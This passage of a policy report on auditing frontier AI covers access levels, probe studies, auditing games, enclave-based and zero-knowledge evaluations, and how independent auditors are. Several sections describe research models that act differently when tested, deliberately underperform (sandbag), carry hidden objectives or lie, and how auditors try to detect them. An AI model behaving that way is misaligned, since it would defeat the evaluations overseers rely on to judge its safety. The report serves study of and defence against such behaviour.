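More trials of the same kind would not have helped that evaluator, because they would only have measured more precisely how the model behaves in tests. Access to the model's internals might have helped. The same work describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations until it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

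### The argument for access to internals

Much of the debate over access goes back to Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that queries can prove that a failure exists, but that without further assumptions no finite number of queries can guarantee that none exists. An auditor who understood the model's internal calculations could predict its behaviour for whole classes of input, including untested ones. Researchers have achieved this understanding mainly for simple tasks, and Casper and colleagues accept that extending it to large models is an unsolved problem.

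Their more practical argument is that an auditor with only black-box access can use just four of the ten techniques they list for testing a model. An auditor with the weights can also calculate gradients, which show how to change an input to make a failure more likely, so the auditor doesn't have to search by trial and error. The auditor can change the model's internal values directly or fine-tune the model.

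An auditor may want to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare many pairs of answers. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If no classifier could detect the user's politics from the model's activations, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics.

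Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access: documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. They see documents as a necessary addition to tests of the model, not a substitute for them, because documents can help auditors decide what to test for. For instance, an auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers during training knows which biases to look for.

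"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concedes that some black-box attacks work about as well as white-box ones, particularly against language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. This weakens the claim that rigorous audits always need access to a model's internals. The paper's recommendation that every audit report state what access the auditor had still holds, because readers cannot otherwise tell which problems the auditor could have found.

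*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) presents black-box access more favourably, as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more than this minimum, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

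### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure the answer. They simulated auditors with small neural networks, which they call probes, and gave each probe a different combination of three resources:

- Access began with the model's output alone. The next level added raw scores or word probabilities, and further levels added the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the model's calculation), starting with the one nearest the output.
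- Data meant the number of queries that the auditor could make, or of transcripts the auditor could study.
- Compute meant the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

For each of three tasks, they trained a probe with every combination of these resources, repeating each combination 64 times with different random choices. They could then draw curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits to see, for example, how many extra queries would make up for losing a hidden layer.

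| Audit task | Models under audit | Data | Probe size in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 queries per estimate | 500–200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 queries per model | 500–100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100–3,000 transcripts per model | 1,200–30,000 |

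The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring tool approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. Larger probes reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Access beyond the model's outputs mattered little because the gap is calculated from those outputs. The main difficulty is estimating two averages from a small sample. On this evidence, an auditor under New York City's hiring law would usually gain more from data on extra candidates than from inspecting the software's internals.

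**Manipulated answers.** In this task, the developer sometimes reports the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Goyal and colleagues rated each probe on how well it separated manipulated answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes that used only the model's yes-or-no output stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or parameters they had. Adding the model's raw score raised the average rating by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. With all of this access, the average was roughly 0.7, which is useful but far from reliable.

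Many inputs could produce the same yes or no answer, so the answer doesn't show which one did. The layer nearest the input probably keeps details that later layers discard. A dishonest developer would also find it harder to fake consistent internal values across several layers than to change a single answer. More data helped only up to about 100 queries per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

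This result limits the fairness finding, because the fairness probes received honest answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) also finds that providers can manipulate black-box fairness audits. An auditor who sees only outputs can therefore measure fairness well if the company is honest, but may have no way to tell whether it is.

**Lies.** In the third task, probes judged whether a language model's reply was a lie and were scored on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probes 25 times as large raised the score by at most 0.035. The table shows the combined effect of access and data.

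| Access | 3,000 transcripts | 100 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.90 | about 0.73 |
| One hidden layer | 0.98 | 0.92 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer were slightly more useful than 3,000 without any, but the results varied by model. With only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and for Mistral, extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. An access rule based on tests of Gemma could therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

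The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More transcripts often reduced the score further. More access also reduced it for one kind of lie, in which a model chooses a different answer under pressure. The probes had probably learned details specific to the lies in their training data. A real auditor would face the same problem, since nobody can supply labelled examples of an undiscovered deception.

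Goyal and colleagues warn that their curves do not represent all audits. Most of the models were tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the lies came from a benchmark in which the researchers already knew the right labels. Their charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, whereas a real auditor usually gets one attempt. A better method, however, might achieve more with the same resources. They did not test access to fine-tuning, training data or company documents, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable. The study is good evidence that the access an auditor needs depends on the question, but its numbers should not go into a law.

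### Auditing games

Auditing games come closer to real audits. The organisers build a model with a known problem, and people who do not know what the problem is try to find it.

In a game that Anthropic published in 2025, teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and a team with only API access did not. This supports the case for deeper access, but it does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

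*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran. One team built five models. Two deliberately underperformed on at least one test, and the other three were honest but had harmless quirks that might raise false alarms. The earlier Anthropic game had no such decoys. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were underperforming.

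| Phase | Time | Permitted methods | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 person-hours | Reading answers, trying different prompts, examining activations | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | A further 80 person-hours | Training the models as well | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the auditors suspected all three honest models. They also missed one of the underperforming models and named it as the only one they would confidently deploy. A detector that read the models' activations had flagged that model, but the auditors did not trust the detector, which also reacted to harmless quirks in other models.

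Training was more useful. When the auditors trained the missed model on a single correct example of a task, its scores rose so sharply that they identified it as underperforming. They also cleared one of the honest models but dropped their correct suspicion of the other underperforming model. Later analysis suggested that training on the right task would have exposed that model too, but the auditors did not have time to try it. Training also improved some honest models, one of them by ten percentage points on a difficult science test, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

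Taylor and colleagues caution that one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate how often such methods work. The auditors also used outputs and activations together in the first phase, so the game did not compare the two. The game does show that people can look inside a model and still reach the wrong conclusion, and that permission to train a model may be more useful than permission to observe it.

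Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, and used an AI agent as the auditor. The agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

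The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best black-box tools, which used another AI model to write many varied prompts. None of the white-box tools did as well. They were most useful on one group of models, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One white-box tool reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%.

These results are the strongest evidence against the view that auditors need access to internals, but they depend heavily on the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed relevant evidence that the agent didn't use, because it ignored the tool, could not separate the evidence from noise or drew no conclusion from it. Their agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might have used the same tools better. The gains from the black-box tools also largely disappeared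 for the models that were hardest to audit. And because every model had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark could not measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that had none.

### Checking that customers use the tested model

An auditor who has the weights of the tested model can use a local copy to check that customers are getting the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an auditor who sends prompts to the product, collects the replies and calculates how likely the local copy would have been to produce each one. Replies that the copy would almost never have produced suggest that the product is running a different model.

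A company could make a substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to the substitute model. If it diverted 1% of requests at random, there would be about a 5% chance that none of an auditor's 300 prompts reached the substitute. This is the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound. Even if three prompts did reach it, the replies might look like normal variation. The auditor must also allow for legitimate differences in settings. Detection is harder still without the weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how well several detection methods, including asking the model what it is, work against providers that try to evade them.

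A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, offers a more direct check. Even a tiny change to the model's weights produces a different hash, so the auditor could compare the hash of the model that passed the tests with the hash of the model that serves customers. A hash reported by the company would be a management representation, so researchers propose having the hardware calculate and sign it inside a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner should be unable to tamper with.

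*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out the steps for a model that helps a public agency to assess grant applications:

1. When the system starts, the processor calculates hashes of the weights, the instructions to the model and the software that runs it.
2. The processor signs the result, together with the time and a fresh number, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
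3. A verifier independent of the agency compares the hashes with those of the approved system, which the agency published in advance.

In an audit of the release claim, the published hash would belong to the model that passed the dangerous-capability tests. *Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the idea to individual answers. The protected hardware runs only a model whose hash matches that of the audited model, and it gives the user a signed record linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer.

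A hash shows only whether two files are identical, and companies often have good reasons to change a file. They may, for example, compress a model by storing its weights with less precision to save money. *Attestable Audits* proposes that the protected hardware make the compressed version and certify which model it came from. The auditor may still need to repeat some tests in case compression changed the model's behavior. The signed record must also cover the filters and instructions around the model. The hardware can certify only what runs on it, so a company could still serve some customers from other machines without the record showing it.

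In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* described this technology as nearly ready for production, but said it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. If it works, an auditor could verify one important claim very reliably without examining the weights. The auditor would instead need rights over the company's servers, which neither a model API nor a set of documents provides.

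### An experiment to settle the dispute

The evidence so far suggests that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor who sees only outputs can estimate a fairness gap if the company reports them honestly, but cannot show that it did so or rule out rare failures. Experiments on hidden behaviour and deliberate underperformance have produced conflicting results, partly because the auditors had different skills and different kinds of access.

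A better experiment would randomly assign teams of equally skilled auditors to four levels of access: outputs alone; outputs and company documents; outputs, documents and activations; and all three plus permission to train the model. Each team would have the same amount of time. Some models would have a serious fault and others only harmless quirks. The organisers would define a correct finding in advance, then count both faults found and false alarms. They could repeat the audits with more time to learn whether extra weeks make up for less access.

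The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing games. The organisers would need roughly 90 audits of faulty models at each level of access to distinguish reliably between a team that finds 50% of faults and one that finds 70%. The British game took 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, 90 audits at each of four levels would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work, not counting audits of the honest models. A large developer or a government institute could afford this.

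If auditors with only outputs and documents did as well as those with more access, legislators could reasonably leave access to model internals out of audit laws. If auditors who could train the models found many more faults without raising more false alarms, the case for requiring that access would be strong. The choice of faults would matter as much as the number of audits, because faults that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident. Developers could help by supplying old versions of their models in which they discovered serious faults only later.

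## Giving access without exposing secrets

Auditors who can examine a model's internals or train it may find faults that others miss, but this access could also expose the developer's most closely guarded secrets. Engineers have devised ways to reduce the risk of leaks and theft, including supervised reading rooms and cryptographic proofs.

### The case against deep access

Much of a developer's investment is in its weights, which are easy to copy. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. A company cannot recall stolen weights. A criminal group or hostile government could remove the model's safeguards with a little further training, so a theft could harm the public as well as the company. An audit organisation that held a copy would probably be easier to steal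 from than the developer.

Developers also have trade secrets in their model designs, data and training methods. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators who work for several developers might pass on such knowledge without meaning to. A confidentiality agreement can forbid an evaluator from describing one developer's method to another, but an evaluator who learned that the method failed will still know this when working for the other developer.

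Testing safeguards is itself risky, because an evaluator who finds a way past a filter knows something an attacker would want. A dishonest evaluator could also use a version of the model without refusal training to plan a cyberattack. Customers' conversations may contain medical or financial details, and showing them to an auditor might break the company's contracts or privacy law. Setting up secure access also takes staff time, often from the specialists who protect the company against real attacks.

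Ordinary API access carries some risks. A customer can look for ways around the filters, or train a rival model on the answers. If the API returns detailed scores, a customer may also be able to learn part of the model's design, as Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024. A language model ends its calculation with a list of *d* numbers, which it multiplies by a fixed matrix to score perhaps 100,000 possible next pieces of text. Every set of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *d* patterns. A customer who collects more than *d* sets can calculate how many patterns they contain and so learn *d*, a basic measure of the model's size.

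An API also exposes the auditor's secrets, because the company receives every test question in readable form and may later train a model on it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. A company can promise not to keep the questions, but the auditor has to trust that promise.

These objections justify strict controls on access more than a refusal to grant it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and outside security testers. Model weights need more protection than most documents because a leak could not be undone, so most proposals keep them on machines the developer controls or inside protected hardware.

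### Reading rooms and confidentiality agreements

In the simplest arrangement, which requires no new technology, the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and reads documents at the company's offices, on a company computer and perhaps with an escort. Charnock and colleagues describe further controls from other industries, including background checks, accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file the auditor opens. The company can also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything.

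Brundage and colleagues would let only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a stricter agreement. If the material is too sensitive even for them, an AI system could summarise it for the auditor, who would then have to trust that system. If the company chose and ran the system without outside checks, the summary would be little better than a management representation.

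### White-box tests through an interface

A developer can also build an API that lets auditors run white-box tests without releasing the weights to them, an arrangement researchers call structured access. An auditor might ask for the activations from one layer, or ask to fine-tune a copy of the model on 50 examples. The developer's servers would run the request and return the results.

The company can limit the number of requests the auditor makes and block any that might reveal too much. But it can also see what the auditor is looking for, and the auditor must trust the company to run the tests on the right model. A company that wanted to hide a fault could run them on a different model.

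### How a secure enclave protects both sides

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, can address both problems. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. Anyone can use the manufacturer's published certificates to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that it destroys afterwards.

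The chip signs hashes of the software it has loaded. Each side can check this signed record, called an attestation, against the software they agreed to use. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical file, anyone can rebuild the software to confirm which code a hash matches.

Both sides may also want to hide some of their code. Trask and colleagues observe that even secret code consists largely of simple public operations, such as adding two lists of numbers. They propose letting a company black out parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

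### An enclave-based evaluation of Gemini

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of this approach on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the test questions. AVERI ran one evaluation and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran another. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, provided the system that coordinated the work.

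AVERI's evaluation used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The procedure has six steps:

1. Google prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. AVERI prepares prompts that no model has processed before, on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.
2. One party starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
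3. Each party requests an attestation, checks that it is recent and comes from a genuine chip, and compares the hashes.
4. The parties send their material into the enclave through encrypted connections and review each other's code. The enclave runs the code only after both approve it.
5. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave. AVERI decrypts the answers, and its staff grade them.
6. The enclave shuts down and destroys its memory key.

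The pilot did not fully achieve this design. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not have every part checked, because Google would have needed a major engineering effort to replace all its proprietary code with public operations. Outsiders also could not exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation.

Enclaves normally protect a user from the cloud company, on the assumption that the cloud company and the chip maker will not collude. In this pilot, Google provided both the cloud and the model, so the secrecy of AVERI's prompts still depended partly on Google, although they were better protected than in an ordinary API test. The technical report gives no safety scores for the model, so the pilot is evidence only about the method.

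### Model sizes and costs

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot involving Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. The two organisations used public stand-ins for their confidential material, so no real secrets were at risk. The table compares the two pilots with the prototype in *Attestable Audits*.

| Trial | Model | Test material | Hardware | Reported speed |
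|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and UK institute, 2024 | GPT-2 | Five rows of a public biology data set | Nvidia H100 | 28 minutes in total, including 71 seconds for transfer and computing |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Ordinary processors | 1.84 tokens (pieces of text) a second, against 202 on a graphics chip |
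| Google and AVERI, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unused AILuminate prompts | One Nvidia H100 | Not measured |

The 2025 prototype was slow mainly because its enclave could not use a graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost on ordinary processors without an enclave.

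Enclaves that include graphics chips are much faster. Both pilots' reports cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5% overhead, but *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) measured a throughput overhead of 35% to 63% for an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H200, with the lower figure for large batches of requests. Most audits could probably afford this, since skilled staff cost more than the computing time.

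Model size is a harder problem. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes enclave tests on open models with up to 70 billion parameters, but Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing beyond trillions. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 chips like the 80-gigabyte H100 in the Gemini pilot. Trask and colleagues say the next milestone is an enclave that spans many such chips. The timing of messages between the chips might also reveal details of the model's design.

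Users must still trust chip makers to protect their keys and fix flaws. *Attestable Audits* lists several published attacks on enclaves, including one that manipulates memory addresses. Running an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers would let readers choose which attestation to trust, but a flaw in any one enclave could leak the model or the questions. Schambach and colleagues add that an administrator with ordinary cloud-management tools may be able to enter a protected machine. Their system therefore releases decryption keys only to an application that has proved what software it is running.

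### A zero-knowledge audit

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and neither has to trust a chip maker. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes how a company can run an agreed calculation on its secret weights and training data, then produce a proof that anyone can check later.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use the example of an insurance company with a secret model for deciding claims. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the model decides at least 95% of test claims correctly. A sound audit could work as follows:

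1. The company publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model and a random number. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the company cannot later claim that it stands for a different one.
2. The auditor chooses new test claims and sends them to the company.
3. The company runs the model on the claims and generates a proof that the committed model decided at least 95% of them correctly.
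4. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights or training data, then certifies the commitment.
5. When a customer makes a claim, the company returns its decision with another proof, which shows that the certified model produced it.

The company must commit to the model before it sees the test data. Otherwise, it can choose training data that make the model do well only on the test. In one experiment by Luck and colleagues, a model passed with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new examples of the same kind, even though the cryptography worked correctly. Six of the nine recent schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable, often because the schemes used public test data. An auditor also needs new test data for each audit, since the company may have learned the old data during the previous one.

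Generating these proofs takes far more computation than running the model. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) found them far too inefficient for the largest language models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still expected that such privacy tools needed to become more efficient before companies could use them reliably at scale.

A computer must also be able to calculate whether the model meets the pass mark. A program can count correctly decided claims, but deciding whether an answer about biology gives "useful help" takes judgement. Another AI model could grade the answers, but the proof would then have to cover the grading model's work too.

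### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows which model answered and what code ran, but not whether the test was the right one. For example, a secure enclave could certify the company's result of 6 out of 200 on its biology test even though the test was easy.

The company might also have tried many versions and disclosed only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top score. An auditor who keeps the questions secret can count the attempts, but a company can practise on public questions as often as it likes. The proof also doesn't rule out an untested model on another server.

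Enclaves are better suited to planned tests than to open-ended investigations. The auditors in the British sandbagging game changed their methods as their suspicions changed. In the Gemini procedure, the company would have to approve the code for every new test, so it could delay or block a line of inquiry. The two sides could settle on broad types of permitted test in advance, but the company would still have to agree.

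### Technical obstacles and willingness

Enclaves for the largest models, affordable zero-knowledge proofs, and white-box tests that hide a model's design all still need technical work. In the 2024 pilot, the outside researcher could see the model's full design. Future enclave audits would be more convincing if the audited company had no part in verifying the attestation.

For smaller models, Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review, rather than computing. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact at each company could reduce that work. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

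Developers could provide much of the other access now, as Anthropic does for METR's embedded team, if they were willing to pay for the staff time. A supervised computer and a confidentiality agreement would be enough to let an auditor read a company's release records, so the company cannot cite immature cryptography as a reason to withhold them.

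## What makes an auditor independent

An auditor with full access to a developer's systems can still write a misleading report to please the developer. Independence is freedom from pressure to do so, and it depends on several arrangements, including who pays the auditor and who chooses it. METR, for example, takes no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose METR and can decline to renew the agreement.

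### Six sources of influence

| Arrangement | How a company could use it |
|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Choose the firm with the most lenient record |
| Who pays | Take next year's fee to another firm after a critical report |
| What other business they share | Threaten a consulting contract worth more than the audit |
| Who sets the scope | Leave out the riskiest model |
| Who controls publication | Remove the worst finding as a trade secret |
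| Who can dismiss the auditor | End the work before the auditor reaches a conclusion |

AI developers hold most of these powers. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluation team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.

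Shared business can threaten an auditor's independence more than the audit fee does. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture expanded their partnership in December 2025, announcing a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models. A critical report by Faculty could therefore hurt sales of Claude, which Accenture helps customers adopt.

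Control over publication became the main dispute in October 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited unnamed people saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both had publicly endorsed evaluators' freedom to publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

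Even a narrow right to redact can hide information that readers need to judge a risk, because a developer may consider that information a trade secret. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when publication could cause harm. The developer could still correct factual errors, but it could not suppress a finding by disputing the wording.

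### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such arrangements affect what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the most polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid a private firm to measure its pollution and report to the state regulator.

Existing safeguards barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to withdraw a firm's certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some firms were probably reporting pollution levels they had never measured.

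Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants, and a lottery placed about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
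3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

A one-in-five recheck is a stronger deterrent than it may sound, because if an auditor falsified the readings at ten plants, the engineers had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of visiting at least one of them.

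Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare false reporting in the two groups.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
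| Engineers' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The reform therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

The new rules also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mainly because they discharged less water pollution. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator penalized the worst violations most heavily. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less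 than 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomize them separately. They argue that the reforms support one another. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still invent the readings.

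### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors were certified, technically trained and subject to a rotation rule, but many still filed false reports until their incentives changed. Professional standards alone may therefore not make an AI audit reliable if the developer selects and pays the auditor.

Rechecks would be the easiest reform to copy. A second team could recheck an audit of the release claim by picking two of ten releases at random and repeating the first auditor's work on them. The first auditor would not know which two the team would choose.

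Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder to adapt to AI, because competent teams can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is, whereas engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. If an auditor earned more for agreeing with a second team, it might avoid unusual attacks that the other team was unlikely to try.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms audited the plants in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people, including government staff, worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. A simple lottery might assign biologists to look for deceptive behaviour. Limiting the lottery to organisations qualified to lead an audit, which could then hire specialists, would avoid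 this.

An AI auditor may also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in such markets.

The Gujarat reform also depended on a public regulator. The regulator approved the reforms and took part in the study, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, and plants had reason to fear its penalties. An honest report on an AI developer may change little if nobody can penalize the developer for what the report reveals.

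### Financial auditing after Enron

Accountants faced the same conflict of interest when the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and losses. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set several rules for auditors of public companies:

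- An audit firm may not provide certain other services to a client it audits, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems.
- The partner who leads an audit must hand over to another after five years, though the firm can keep the client.
- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm in the previous year.
- A committee of independent directors, not the company's managers, appoints the auditor and sets its fee.

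The ban on other services stops auditors from judging their own work. Desai raises the same concern about an AI evaluator that helped design the controls it examines.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body supervised by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board can register audit firms, set standards, inspect past audits, and fine or bar firms that do poor work. A levy on public companies pays most of the board's costs, so the board does not depend on audit firms for contracts.

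Congress did not require companies to rotate whole audit firms, although three former SEC chairmen supported the requirement. A new firm looks at the client afresh, but it must learn the business from the beginning. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation is not enough by itself, because the next firm has the same reason to please the client. In Sarbanes-Oxley, Congress also left companies paying for their own audits and relied on the oversight board to keep auditors honest.

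### Proposals for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues would apply many of these rules to frontier AI. Lead auditors could not own shares in the developer they audit, and other team members would disclose any they own. Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would observe a cooling-off period.

They would also limit how much an audit firm depends on one client. In other fields, a common warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A specialist firm whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get 17% of its income from each, so it would need other work or a higher limit.

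The paper lists several alternatives to payment by the developer:

- Insurers could pay, since they need accurate estimates of risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to investigate a catastrophe that would cost far more. Two of the paper's authors work for the insurer AIUC.
- Business customers could pay, especially in sectors such as health. They would probably care most about the products they buy, and less about models a developer uses internally.
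- A regulator or an independent body could collect a levy from developers and pay auditors from a common fund, much as in Gujarat.

A levy looks affordable, since even $2 million a year, twice the low estimate for an AAL-2 audit, would be 0.4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million. But developers could regain influence if they controlled the body that distributed the money. Brundage and colleagues would not let a developer pay its own auditor at AAL-3 and above. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but they do not choose among these options.

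They also propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification and separate endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. University researchers could train for it and take part in audits alongside their other work, which would widen the pool of potential auditors with no career at a developer.

An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, would oversee the auditors. It would be a private non-profit, so it could pay more than a public agency, but government would approve its standards. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw accreditation from a firm that did poor work. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments might share the power to appoint them.

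This body would recruit from the same small pool as developers and auditors. It could also do harm if it turned weak early methods into fixed rules. A modest first step would be to give several auditors the same evidence and publish how often they agree.

Independence also requires protection from retaliation. A developer could sue a small auditor over a report that lowered the developer's share price, so the auditor might avoid the riskiest clients. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for protection from retaliation, full independence and broad access.

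### Evaluators who refuse fees

METR and some other evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing fees, but a developer can still withhold its next model. Access to unreleased models is valuable to a research organisation and may be harder to replace than a client's money. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, acknowledge that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead developers to deny them future access. METR has said that its wish to keep good relations with developers affected what it published.

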